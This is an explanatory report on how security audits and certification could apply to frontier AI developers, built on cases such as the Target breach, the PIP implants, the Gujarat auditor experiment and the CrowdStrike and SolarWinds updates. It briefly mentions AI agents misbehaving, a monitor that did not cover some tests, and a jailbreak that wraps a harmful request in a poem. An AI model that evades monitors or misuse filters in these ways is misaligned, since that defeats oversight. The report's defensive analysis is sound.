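Target, an American retail chain, was breached even sooner after its assessment. Its finance chief, John Mulligan, told the Senate that assessors had certified its systems as compliant in September 2013, according to Digital Transactions. On 27 November thieves began taking data from customers' cards. *Breaking the Target* (2017) reports that they stole about 40 million card numbers and 70 million records of personal information, and that credit unions spent more than $200 million just on replacing cards.

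Days after discovering the theft, Target hired security experts from Verizon to examine its network. Their confidential report, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, found that once intruders were inside, nothing stopped them from reaching every cash register in every store.

The assessor may have missed this weakness in September, the standard may have allowed it, or Target may have introduced it afterwards. A better assessor would solve only the first problem, a stricter standard only the second, and more frequent checks only the third.

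Target's assessor was Trustwave, which had also assessed Heartland. A newspaper article reposted on the funsec mailing list listed at least six other companies that had been breached after Trustwave passed them. Trustwave was a very large assessor, so some of its clients were bound to be breached. Judging it fairly would require comparing the breach rate among all its clients with the rate among other assessors' clients, but the card companies kept most of the necessary records secret.

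Banks sued Target and Trustwave. Trustwave denied responsibility, and one of the banks, Trustmark, then withdrew its claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Card Security Firm Trustwave Denies Responsibility in Target Data Breach*. Target told investors that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant after all.

### How long a certificate stays reliable

Visa gave a similar explanation for the Heartland breach. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009) reports that a Visa executive accepted that Heartland had passed its assessment but blamed "the lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". This is a reasonable point, because an assessor can check only what exists at the time, but it is also very convenient for the card companies. Investigators look much harder after a breach than an assessor does beforehand, so they will usually find some broken rule.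 If the card companies then blame every breach on non-compliance, no breach can count as evidence that the standard is too weak.

Even a perfect assessment loses value quickly. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that a certified company breaks a requirement, perhaps because an engineer opens a connection and forgets to close it, and that nobody notices until the next assessment. Then:

chance of a lapse within *n* weeks = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

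If 1% of compliant companies start breaking a requirement each week and continue until their next assessment, 12% will be in breach after a quarter, 23% after six months and 41% after a year. With annual assessments, about 22% of the companies with valid certificates will be breaking a requirement on an average day. Quarterly assessments would cut this to about 6%. The 1% is invented, but any steady rate of lapses would produce a similar pattern.

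Frontier developers change their models and internal tools constantly, so their certificates would probably go out of date faster than a shop's. Before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor could have correctly certified that OpenAI had monitoring software, even though the software was not running on the tests that went wrong. Software that continuously reported whether it was running would reduce this problem, but an agency would still need inspectors to look for machines where the company had never installed it.

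### Who could cut off an AI developer

Cloud companies and chip makers are the most obvious candidates for the card companies' role, because AI developers need enormous computing power. These suppliers could write a security standard into their contracts and stop serving any developer that failed to meet it.

Chip makers and cloud companies have a much weaker motive to enforce a security standard than banks do. A bank loses money when thieves steal card numbers from a shop, while a chip maker loses little when thieves steal a model trained on its chips. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. They might enforce the standard leniently for those developers and use it against competitors. A developer that owns its data centres does not depend on cloud companies, so it could ignore the standard, at least until it needed new chips.

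Insurers would have a better motive if they had to pay for the damage. They could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, but this would matter only if the law or major customers required insurance. Large customers could also insist on a certificate, and governments are the most promising candidates because they buy a lot of AI and have national security reasons to care about theft and tampering.

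None of these has as much power as the card networks have over shops. An international agency without its own legal powers would probably need several of them to act together, or national governments to make its certificate compulsory.

### RAND's comparison of security regimes

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues looked at how eight American regimes get companies to follow security rules. (The text refers to seven, but one of the tables lists eight.) The regimes cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified information held by contractors, other sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards.

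Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that a regime needs, and find that it works less well when any of them is weak:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity.** The body in charge needs authority, money and expertise. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 people at one point, while reported breaches and complaints rose sharply.
- **Security requirements.** Companies need a clear standard, and someone has to keep it current. The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.
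- **Compliance verification.** Someone independent has to check. The study cites the test of payment card scanners as an example of weak checking.
- **Enforcement.** Companies must lose something if they fail, such as money, a contract or their reputation.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because little data on companies' performance is public. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their four elements are a sensible checklist, but the study cannot show how much each matters.

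The study then describes four approaches for AI. The first is the compulsory national regime that Brackwater's story drew on. The second would require security approval for models that federal agencies use, with independent assessors and a new review after major changes to a model. In the third, an industry consortium would certify developers that choose to join. In the fourth and loosest, companies would regulate themselves, with government help such as intelligence about hackers, staff vetting and simulated attacks. The table gives the study's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

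| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The consortium, which Mitch and colleagues call the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization, most resembles the card council. One committee would write the standard, another would accredit auditors, and a third would review audits and decide whom to certify. A neutral panel would settle disputes between developers and auditors. Government officials could attend the committees but not vote, so the consortium would have less official supervision than the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's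 decisions. It could suspend or withdraw a certificate and publish the reasons.

The consortium's main weakness, according to the study, is that developers would have less reason to join than under either government regime. The consortium might therefore keep its standard lenient to attract them. Mitch and colleagues also see some advantages. Developers know their own systems, could update the standard quickly, and may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. An expert committee might also find cheap measures that work better than expensive ones.

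The study argues that even the industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards depend on powers authorised by government, which the AI industry lacks. This is true of electricity, where voluntary rules failed until Congress backed them with penalties. It is much less true of payment cards, because the card companies' power comes mainly from owning the networks. An industry body can apparently work with little legal backing if its owners control something everyone else needs.

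Mitch and colleagues explain that the card industry created its standard because one careless business could damage the whole payment system, so its members had a shared interest in stopping fraud. The worst harm from a stolen AI model, however, might fall on people with no connection to the AI industry. In such cases, as with chemical plants and nuclear reactors, the researchers find that companies have too little reason to spend on security.

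A consortium would have more influence if governments bought AI only from developers it had certified. That would combine two of RAND's approaches and give the certificate commercial value. But a developer with enough private customers could refuse to join, and governments might be reluctant to give up the best model available if its developer failed an audit.

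## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that finds too many faults may lose a client. A German certifier kept approving a French breast implant maker for more than seven years while the company filled many of its implants with the wrong silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose the auditors of industrial plants, who paid them and who checked their work, and false reports fell by about 80%. An agency that accredits AI auditors could copy much of this experiment, but it would struggle to find enough qualified people. The EU's AI Act lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves instead of requiring an outside auditor.

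### Europe's private certifiers

Since the 1980s, EU law has set only the essential requirements for many products and left the technical details to European standards bodies. A manufacturer puts a CE mark on its product to declare that it complies. Low-risk products need no outside check, but riskier ones need approval from a notified body, a certifier that an EU country has judged competent and reported to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*.

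A medical device manufacturer can use a certifier, called a notified body, from any EU country, and one approval lets it sell the device throughout the EU. If one country designates a careless certifier, patients in all the others are at risk.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French implant maker, hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV was responsible for approving PIP's quality system (the procedures for making and checking implants), examining the design of the implants, and continuing to check that PIP followed the approved procedures. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed that approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV certified the design.

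### How PIP hid the gel

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, described the fraud in a ruling on TÜV's liability. PIP's approved design used a medical gel from NuSil, an American supplier. From October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. It deleted its purchases of this gel from its computer records, and its employees hid the gel whenever they knew auditors were coming.

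Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that TÜV assessed the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance and never tested an implant.

TÜV could still have caught PIP by simply comparing the gel it bought with the implants it made, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's stocks with its deliveries. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that supposedly contained it, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal, but the French courts found that it had not falsified its records of NuSil gel.

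TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds because PIP bought many materials for many products, and an auditor would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties might excuse an auditor for missing a small shortfall, but PIP had bought none of the relevant material for a year in which production rose sharply.

French health inspectors found the unapproved gel during a two-day visit in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès pour le certificateur TÜV*. Some contained the approved gel, but a woman could find out which kind she had only by having her implants removed.

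### What the courts decided

PIP went bankrupt within weeks, so many patients sued TÜV instead. In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt claimed €40,000, but a regional appeal court ruled that TÜV owed patients no duty of care because its assessment was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products.

Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court to interpret the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) rejected the appeal court's view of notified bodies' purpose and held that they exist to protect patients. However, it found that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, and had to do so only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. This gave certifiers an incentive to look less carefully, because they would then find less evidence and have less to do.

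The EU court left liability to national law. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court ruled that patients had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP but that TÜV could be liable on other grounds, according to MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020).

A French appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision. In 2021 the Aix court held TÜV responsible. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in total, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected another 6,205 claims because those women's documents did not prove that they had the certified model.

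In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been at fault but sent the question of damages to another court. The Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. Lawyers had announced that February that TÜV would have to pay 13 victims between €7,000 and €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

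The threat of damages gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but a weak one if courts take more than a decade to decide.

### Tighter rules, same customer

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) says that PIP heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device laws. Under the regulation that followed, notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. An auditor should generally not lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the Commission and other countries help assess notified bodies before a country designates them.

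PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so if surprise visits had taken place every five years, at least one would have occurred during the fraud. But five years is a long time for patients to wait, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* argues that the new regulation remains deficient and that patients need the right to sue certifiers.

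### The experiment in Gujarat

The PIP case can't show how much of TÜV's failure came from being paid by PIP, because TÜV may have done only the minimum that the rules required. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of an auditor's incentives directly in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor.

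In Gujarat, safeguards that looked strict on paper did not work. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. An agency whose only power was to accredit auditors would have much the same tools. Plants in Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

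The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
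- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the levels auditors reported with the true levels in both groups.

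Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

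Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above them. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the average effect look larger. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

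Honest audits could affect pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. Better auditors would do much less for AI security if the licensing agency ignored their reports.

### Why the reforms came as a package

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately, so their results cannot show which change had the largest effect.

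The changes also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite occasional checks of its readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measurement. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a generous fee, skip the work and accept a bribe as well.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of that second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

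In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new rules also require auditors' work to be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The experiment tested random assignment and double-checking alongside central payment and accuracy bonuses, so it cannot show how well the first two measures work without the other two.

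### When honesty pays

An auditor has a financial reason to report honestly if:

chance of detection × cost of losing accreditation > business gained by leniency

Take an auditor with five AI developers as clients, each worth $1 million a year in profit. The figures are invented. Losing its accreditation would cost the auditor three years of profit from all five, or $15 million. One client wants a lenient report and will otherwise leave, which would cost the auditor two years of profit from that client, or $2 million. The agency re-checks 20% of audits, and a re-check exposes a lenient report half the time, so the chance of detection is 10%:

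10% × $15 million = $1.5 million

The auditor's expected loss from leniency is less than the $2 million at stake, so it has a financial incentive to be lenient. If the agency re-checked 30% of audits, the expected loss would rise to $2.25 million, and the auditor would be better off being honest.

However, an auditor can lose its accreditation only once, so each further lenient report adds less risk than the one before. If all five clients want leniency, the auditor gains $10 million by agreeing. With 30% of audits re-checked, the chance that the agency catches at least one of the five reports is:

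1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The expected loss is then about $8.3 million. This auditor would be better off lying for all its clients than for none, even though a single lie would not be worth the risk.

Assigning auditors changes the other side of the formula, the auditor's gain. If the agency chooses and pays the auditor, the client cannot switch auditors, so the auditor gains only what it saves by skipping work, which is $0.5 million per audit in the table.

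| Who chooses the auditor | Audits re-checked | One lenient report: gain / expected loss | Five lenient reports: gain / expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | $2m / $1.5m | $10m / $6.1m |
| Developer | 30% | $2m / $2.25m | $10m / $8.3m |
| Agency | 20% | $0.5m / $1.5m | $2.5m / $6.1m |

Honesty is the better strategy in both cases only if the agency chooses the auditor. If developers choose the auditor, the agency would have to re-check about 40% of audits to get the same result.

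These calculations assume that the agency always withdraws accreditation when it catches an auditor. If it did so only a third of the time, the expected losses would fall by about two thirds, and auditors would no longer clearly be better off being honest, even in the bottom row. Auditors would also know that an agency with only a few qualified auditors would be reluctant to lose one.

### Copying the experiment for AI

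An accrediting agency could assign auditors itself and pay them from a standard fee that it charges developers. Developers would object to revealing their secrets to an auditor they did not choose. The agency could let them refuse an auditor for specific reasons, such as recent work for a competitor, but if they could refuse freely, they would in effect be choosing their own auditors again.

Random assignment would also be less effective in such a small industry. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only a handful of auditors examined five to ten large AI developers, each would audit the same companies repeatedly, and its staff might hope to work for them one day.

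Re-checks would work well for standard tests, which a second team can repeat on the same version of a model, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. They would work badly for judgements, such as whether a company's security plan is good enough, because two honest experts may disagree. In those cases, paying auditors to agree with the re-checker could reward them for guessing its opinion. Accuracy bonuses would be safer for questions with a definite answer, such as whether monitoring software was running on a particular machine.

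The agency would also have to tell auditors what to look for, since independence alone might not have helped TÜV find the gel. An AI auditor could compare a data centre's recorded computing time with the training runs and tests the developer declared. A large gap might point to hidden work. Comparing OpenAI's monitoring records with its list of tests before July 2026 could have shown that the monitor did not cover all of them.

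### Which audits governments should do themselves

An agency might do better to use its own staff for the most sensitive audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

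Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and auditors needed sensitive information. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry, since there were fewer audits to do. At the other extreme, radio devices are numerous, fairly low-risk and easy to test, so private auditors do most of the audits.

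Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI audits in a similar way:

| Audit | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Company governance, such as risk management and staff responsibilities | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security of the company's systems and buildings | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard tests that need only the model's answers | Private auditors under public oversight |
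| Tests for critical dangers that need access to the model's internal workings | Public bodies, with experts they appoint |

The last group includes attempts to make a model help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A report on such a test could teach people how to misuse the model, so there is a good case for restricting it to officials with security clearance.

The study is weaker evidence for the rest of the division. It did not measure which regimes prevented the most harm, so it can show what governments do but not whether those choices work. Some of its measures were rough. For example, it used the number of news search results to measure public concern. It also classes aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, although the FAA left most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

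### Access and the shortage of auditors

What an auditor can discover depends on what it is allowed to see. With "black-box" access, it can only send the model questions and study the answers. "White-box" access also lets it examine the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access falls between the two. Stein and colleagues think public bodies will need grey-box or white-box access for some tests, along with access to a developer's buildings and security systems. To study effects on users, these bodies may also need anonymised records of how people use the model.

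They want public bodies to see private auditors' information. Otherwise, the private auditors might learn the most about AI's dangers and have little reason to share what they know. In several of the industries studied, officials first examined companies themselves, used what they learned to write better standards, and then handed more of the work to private auditors. An agency that relied on private auditors from the start could miss this chance to learn.

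Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires people who are hard to hire, namely machine learning engineers and specialists in the danger concerned, such as biologists or security researchers. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70% of the staff on auditing teams are technical specialists.

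The estimate is rough. It assumes an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion, its size in 2024, and the industry has grown a great deal since. AI companies can also usually pay experts more than a government can. The paper suggests keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms for busy periods. That would help, but many of these experts may have worked for a developer or want to, so the agency would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

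### Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adopted the system of notified bodies but uses it sparingly. In 2021, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* recommended that lawmakers strengthen the safeguards around companies' internal checks and replace vague concepts with verifiable criteria. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, still lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those used for hiring and credit decisions.

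A notified body must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the developer has not fully applied the relevant European standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual approval, which may involve a notified body. In both cases the company can choose the notified body and pays for its work, as PIP did.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Without those standards, assessors would have to decide for themselves what the Act's general requirements mean.

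Frontier models come under separate rules and do not need a notified body's approval, although the Commission can evaluate them itself. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 calls for developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

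## Security updates from a single source

A supplier that can repair millions of systems within hours can also damage them that quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many US federal agencies used to manage their networks. Releasing the CrowdStrike update to a few machines first would have prevented most of the damage. A similar trial would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the tampered updates seemed to work normally and carried the company's own signature. Using several suppliers makes a total failure much less likely but may leave more systems unrepaired. An AI agency would also have to persuade governments to let a foreign body install software in their most important AI systems.

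### Safety as a product

A developer can make its own AI safe and still be in danger from a careless developer elsewhere. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) looks for ways to spread a safety method from one AI to all of them. One idea is to sell developers a kit of safety tools, or a service that adapts the tools to their systems and trains their staff. The paper compares this to the antivirus industry and lists it among five approaches that seem safest to expand worldwide.

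Turchin and colleagues expected developers to want the product, because an AI that reliably pursues its developers' goals is useful to them, and buying a proven method saves them research. Selling it would also require no new authority. By contrast, they thought a UN agency that could stop dangerous AI by force would amount to a world government, and that countries might accept one only after a spectacular accident.

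The idea takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper, which acknowledges that a buyer could use the tools to make an AI faithfully pursue a dangerous goal. People buy antivirus software to protect their own computers, and a developer has a similar reason to buy protection against theft of its model. The comparison with antivirus software is weaker for misuse filters, which mostly protect other people and can annoy paying customers. Developers would probably buy too few of these filters, which is the best argument for making some of the software compulsory, like the built-in audit software in the Millennium Project's design.

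### What an agency could send

An agency could already distribute several kinds of protection. The simplest is a patch for the ordinary software that passes users' requests to a model and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Programmers can fix flaws in this software as they would in any other program. But developers each write much of it themselves, so the agency could patch only its own programs and the parts that many companies share.

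Misuse filters, which are often small AI models separate from the main one, most resemble antivirus software. When criminals find a new way to disguise their requests, the agency could send every developer an updated filter. It could also send updated monitors when AI agents misbehave in new ways. Identity checks, which control who can access the weights or use a dangerous feature, would need fewer updates.

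A flaw that a model has learned is much harder to repair than a faulty line of code. Suppose that Brackwater, the invented developer from earlier sections, finds that its model refuses to help make a poison but complies when someone writes the request as a poem. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers set together in training, and nobody knows which ones to change. Brackwater can train the model on examples of poems that it should refuse, but the model may still comply with the same request in a song, or start refusing harmless chemistry homework, so the company has to test it widely again.

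The agency could not send Brackwater's fix to other developers, because their models have different weights. To retrain the other models itself, it would need copies of them, and keeping those copies in one place would let a thief steal them all at once. It would be more sensible for the agency to send out a filter within a day to block poems of this kind, and for each developer to retrain its own model.

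### From the programmer to the machine

Suppose the agency finds a flaw in the access controls it has supplied to Brackwater. The agency's programmers first correct the source code, which is the program as people write it. A build system then turns the code into a file that computers can run. The agency should build the file on several separate systems and compare the results, so that an intruder would have to tamper with all of them in the same way to go undetected.

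Testers run the new file on machines set up like Brackwater's and feed it normal and deliberately strange data. The agency then calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce one.

The agency releases the update to a small share of machines, watches for problems, and gradually sends it to the rest. When the file arrives, Brackwater's updating program checks its signature, size and fingerprint before any other program can use it. The updating program also rejects versions older than those it already knows about, because an attacker could otherwise resend an old file that has a genuine signature and a well-known flaw.

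If the update causes trouble, the agency tells machines to return to the previous version. This instruction needs a new signature, since the machines would otherwise treat the old version as an attack. A machine that cannot start cannot receive the instruction, so it needs a separate recovery program. Microsoft now offers one for Windows that can detect when many machines fail to start and can download a repair.

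### Dividing the keys

Whoever holds the private key can send any program to every machine that trusts it. Many companies therefore divide the power to sign. The Update Framework, a public design that programmers began in 2009 after researchers had found security flaws in all the popular updating systems for Linux, uses four types of key:

- Root keys sign the list of all the other valid keys.
- Targets keys sign the list of genuine files and their fingerprints.
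- Snapshot keys sign a list of current versions, which stops an attacker from mixing old and new parts.
- A timestamp key signs a short-lived notice of the latest list, so that machines notice if someone is hiding updates from them.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp key usually stays online because a computer has to use it often. A thief could do little with it alone. The root keys should stay offline, and the designers can require several of them for each signature. A holder of targets keys can also let another team sign only certain files. An AI agency could let its filter team update filters and nothing else this way. Uptane, a standard for software in vehicles, divides signing similarly so that one stolen key need not endanger the whole system.

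If attackers steal fewer root keys than signing requires, the owner can cancel those keys and issue new ones. If they steal enough to sign, the framework's designers consider safe recovery "nearly impossible" and advise assuming that the attackers have taken over the affected machines.

The internet's domain-name system has one of the most carefully guarded keys of this kind. The system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer can check that a translation is genuine by following a chain of signatures that begins with a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds public ceremonies in which the key is used.

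The key is stored in devices that can destroy it if they detect tampering. Staff never connect these devices to a network, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the outside participants. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires three of seven officers to activate a device. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root list. The officers' deposit boxes each need two keys, one held by the officer and one by the person running the ceremony, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*.

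IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that officials usually meet four times a year and use the root key to approve the working keys for a three-month period. The root key does not sign everyday data, so a slow ceremony need not delay an urgent repair. An AI agency could do the same, with a slow ceremony for its root keys and a smaller group on call to sign repairs.

Dividing a key can reduce the risk from theft. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and that the thefts are independent. A system with one key has a 5% chance of being compromised that year. If a signature needs three of seven keys, the chance falls to about 0.4%, and if it needs five, to about 1 in 170,000. But with a threshold of five, the agency could not sign anything if three officers were ill, missing or uncooperative.

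Software makers need time to distribute a new root key before it comes into use. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the new key's appearance in the root to 11 January 2025. The switch came 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. JPRS, the company that manages Japan's internet names, said in its notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went to plan, but that ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems.

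The mathematical methods behind signatures can also become less secure over time. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would replace the root key's signing method with a stronger one. An agency would need a way to change methods quickly, as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 illustrate.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for signs of an attack on a computer. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. In 2024 the company released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike regarded the detection rules that tell Falcon what to look for as data, not code. It did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

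CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The automated tests missed the error because they accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released also accepted anything in that field, and they worked well.

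On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that did need the 21st value. An automatic checker also expected 21 values, so it approved the rule. When Falcon tried to read the last one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached 8.5 million machines, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

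Withdrawing the update did not help the machines that could no longer start. The failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to Geller (2026) in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

The fault was easy to detect because computers all over the world were crashing. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases rules in stages, tests every field, and lets customers choose when and where to install the rules.

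Microsoft also tightened its requirements for the about 100 security companies in its antivirus programme, which must now release updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president, told CRN that a company that cannot meet the requirements "can't be a partner" and loses access (*Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*). Microsoft sells security software too, so it sets conditions for its own competitors. An AI agency that supplied software and also approved other suppliers would have the same conflict of interest.

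The larger reform is to move security programs out of the kernel, so that a fault in one cannot crash Windows. Geller reported in March 2026 that this work was still at an early stage. But outside the kernel, security software runs more slowly, may notice a malicious program only after it has started, and is easier for that program to switch off. Monitors for AI agents involve a similar choice. A monitor that can block an agent's actions can also bring a company's work to a halt when it fails, while one that only raises an alarm does less damage, but the alarm may come too late.

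### SolarWinds and the genuine signature

The attack on SolarWinds defeated the check that most people rely on. The company's Orion software managed large computer networks, so it had wide access to them. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US government's audit office. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

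According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders left the source code alone and added their own code while the company's systems were building the finished product. Anyone who reviewed the source code would have found nothing wrong. The company then signed the result, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and offered it to customers from late March to early June 2020. Customers' computers could correctly confirm that the update came from SolarWinds.

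SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update but that the intruders broke into fewer than 100. Some of the others never installed the update or installed it on a server with no internet connection. Among the rest, the Russian intruders seem to have chosen customers with valuable intelligence. The customers they broke into included nine federal agencies.

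Nobody noticed the SolarWinds attack for months. FireEye, a private security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later informed SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, complained that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity operation had missed the attack, The Washington Times (2021) reported. A staged release would probably not have exposed the attack either, because the first customers' computers would have seemed to work normally.

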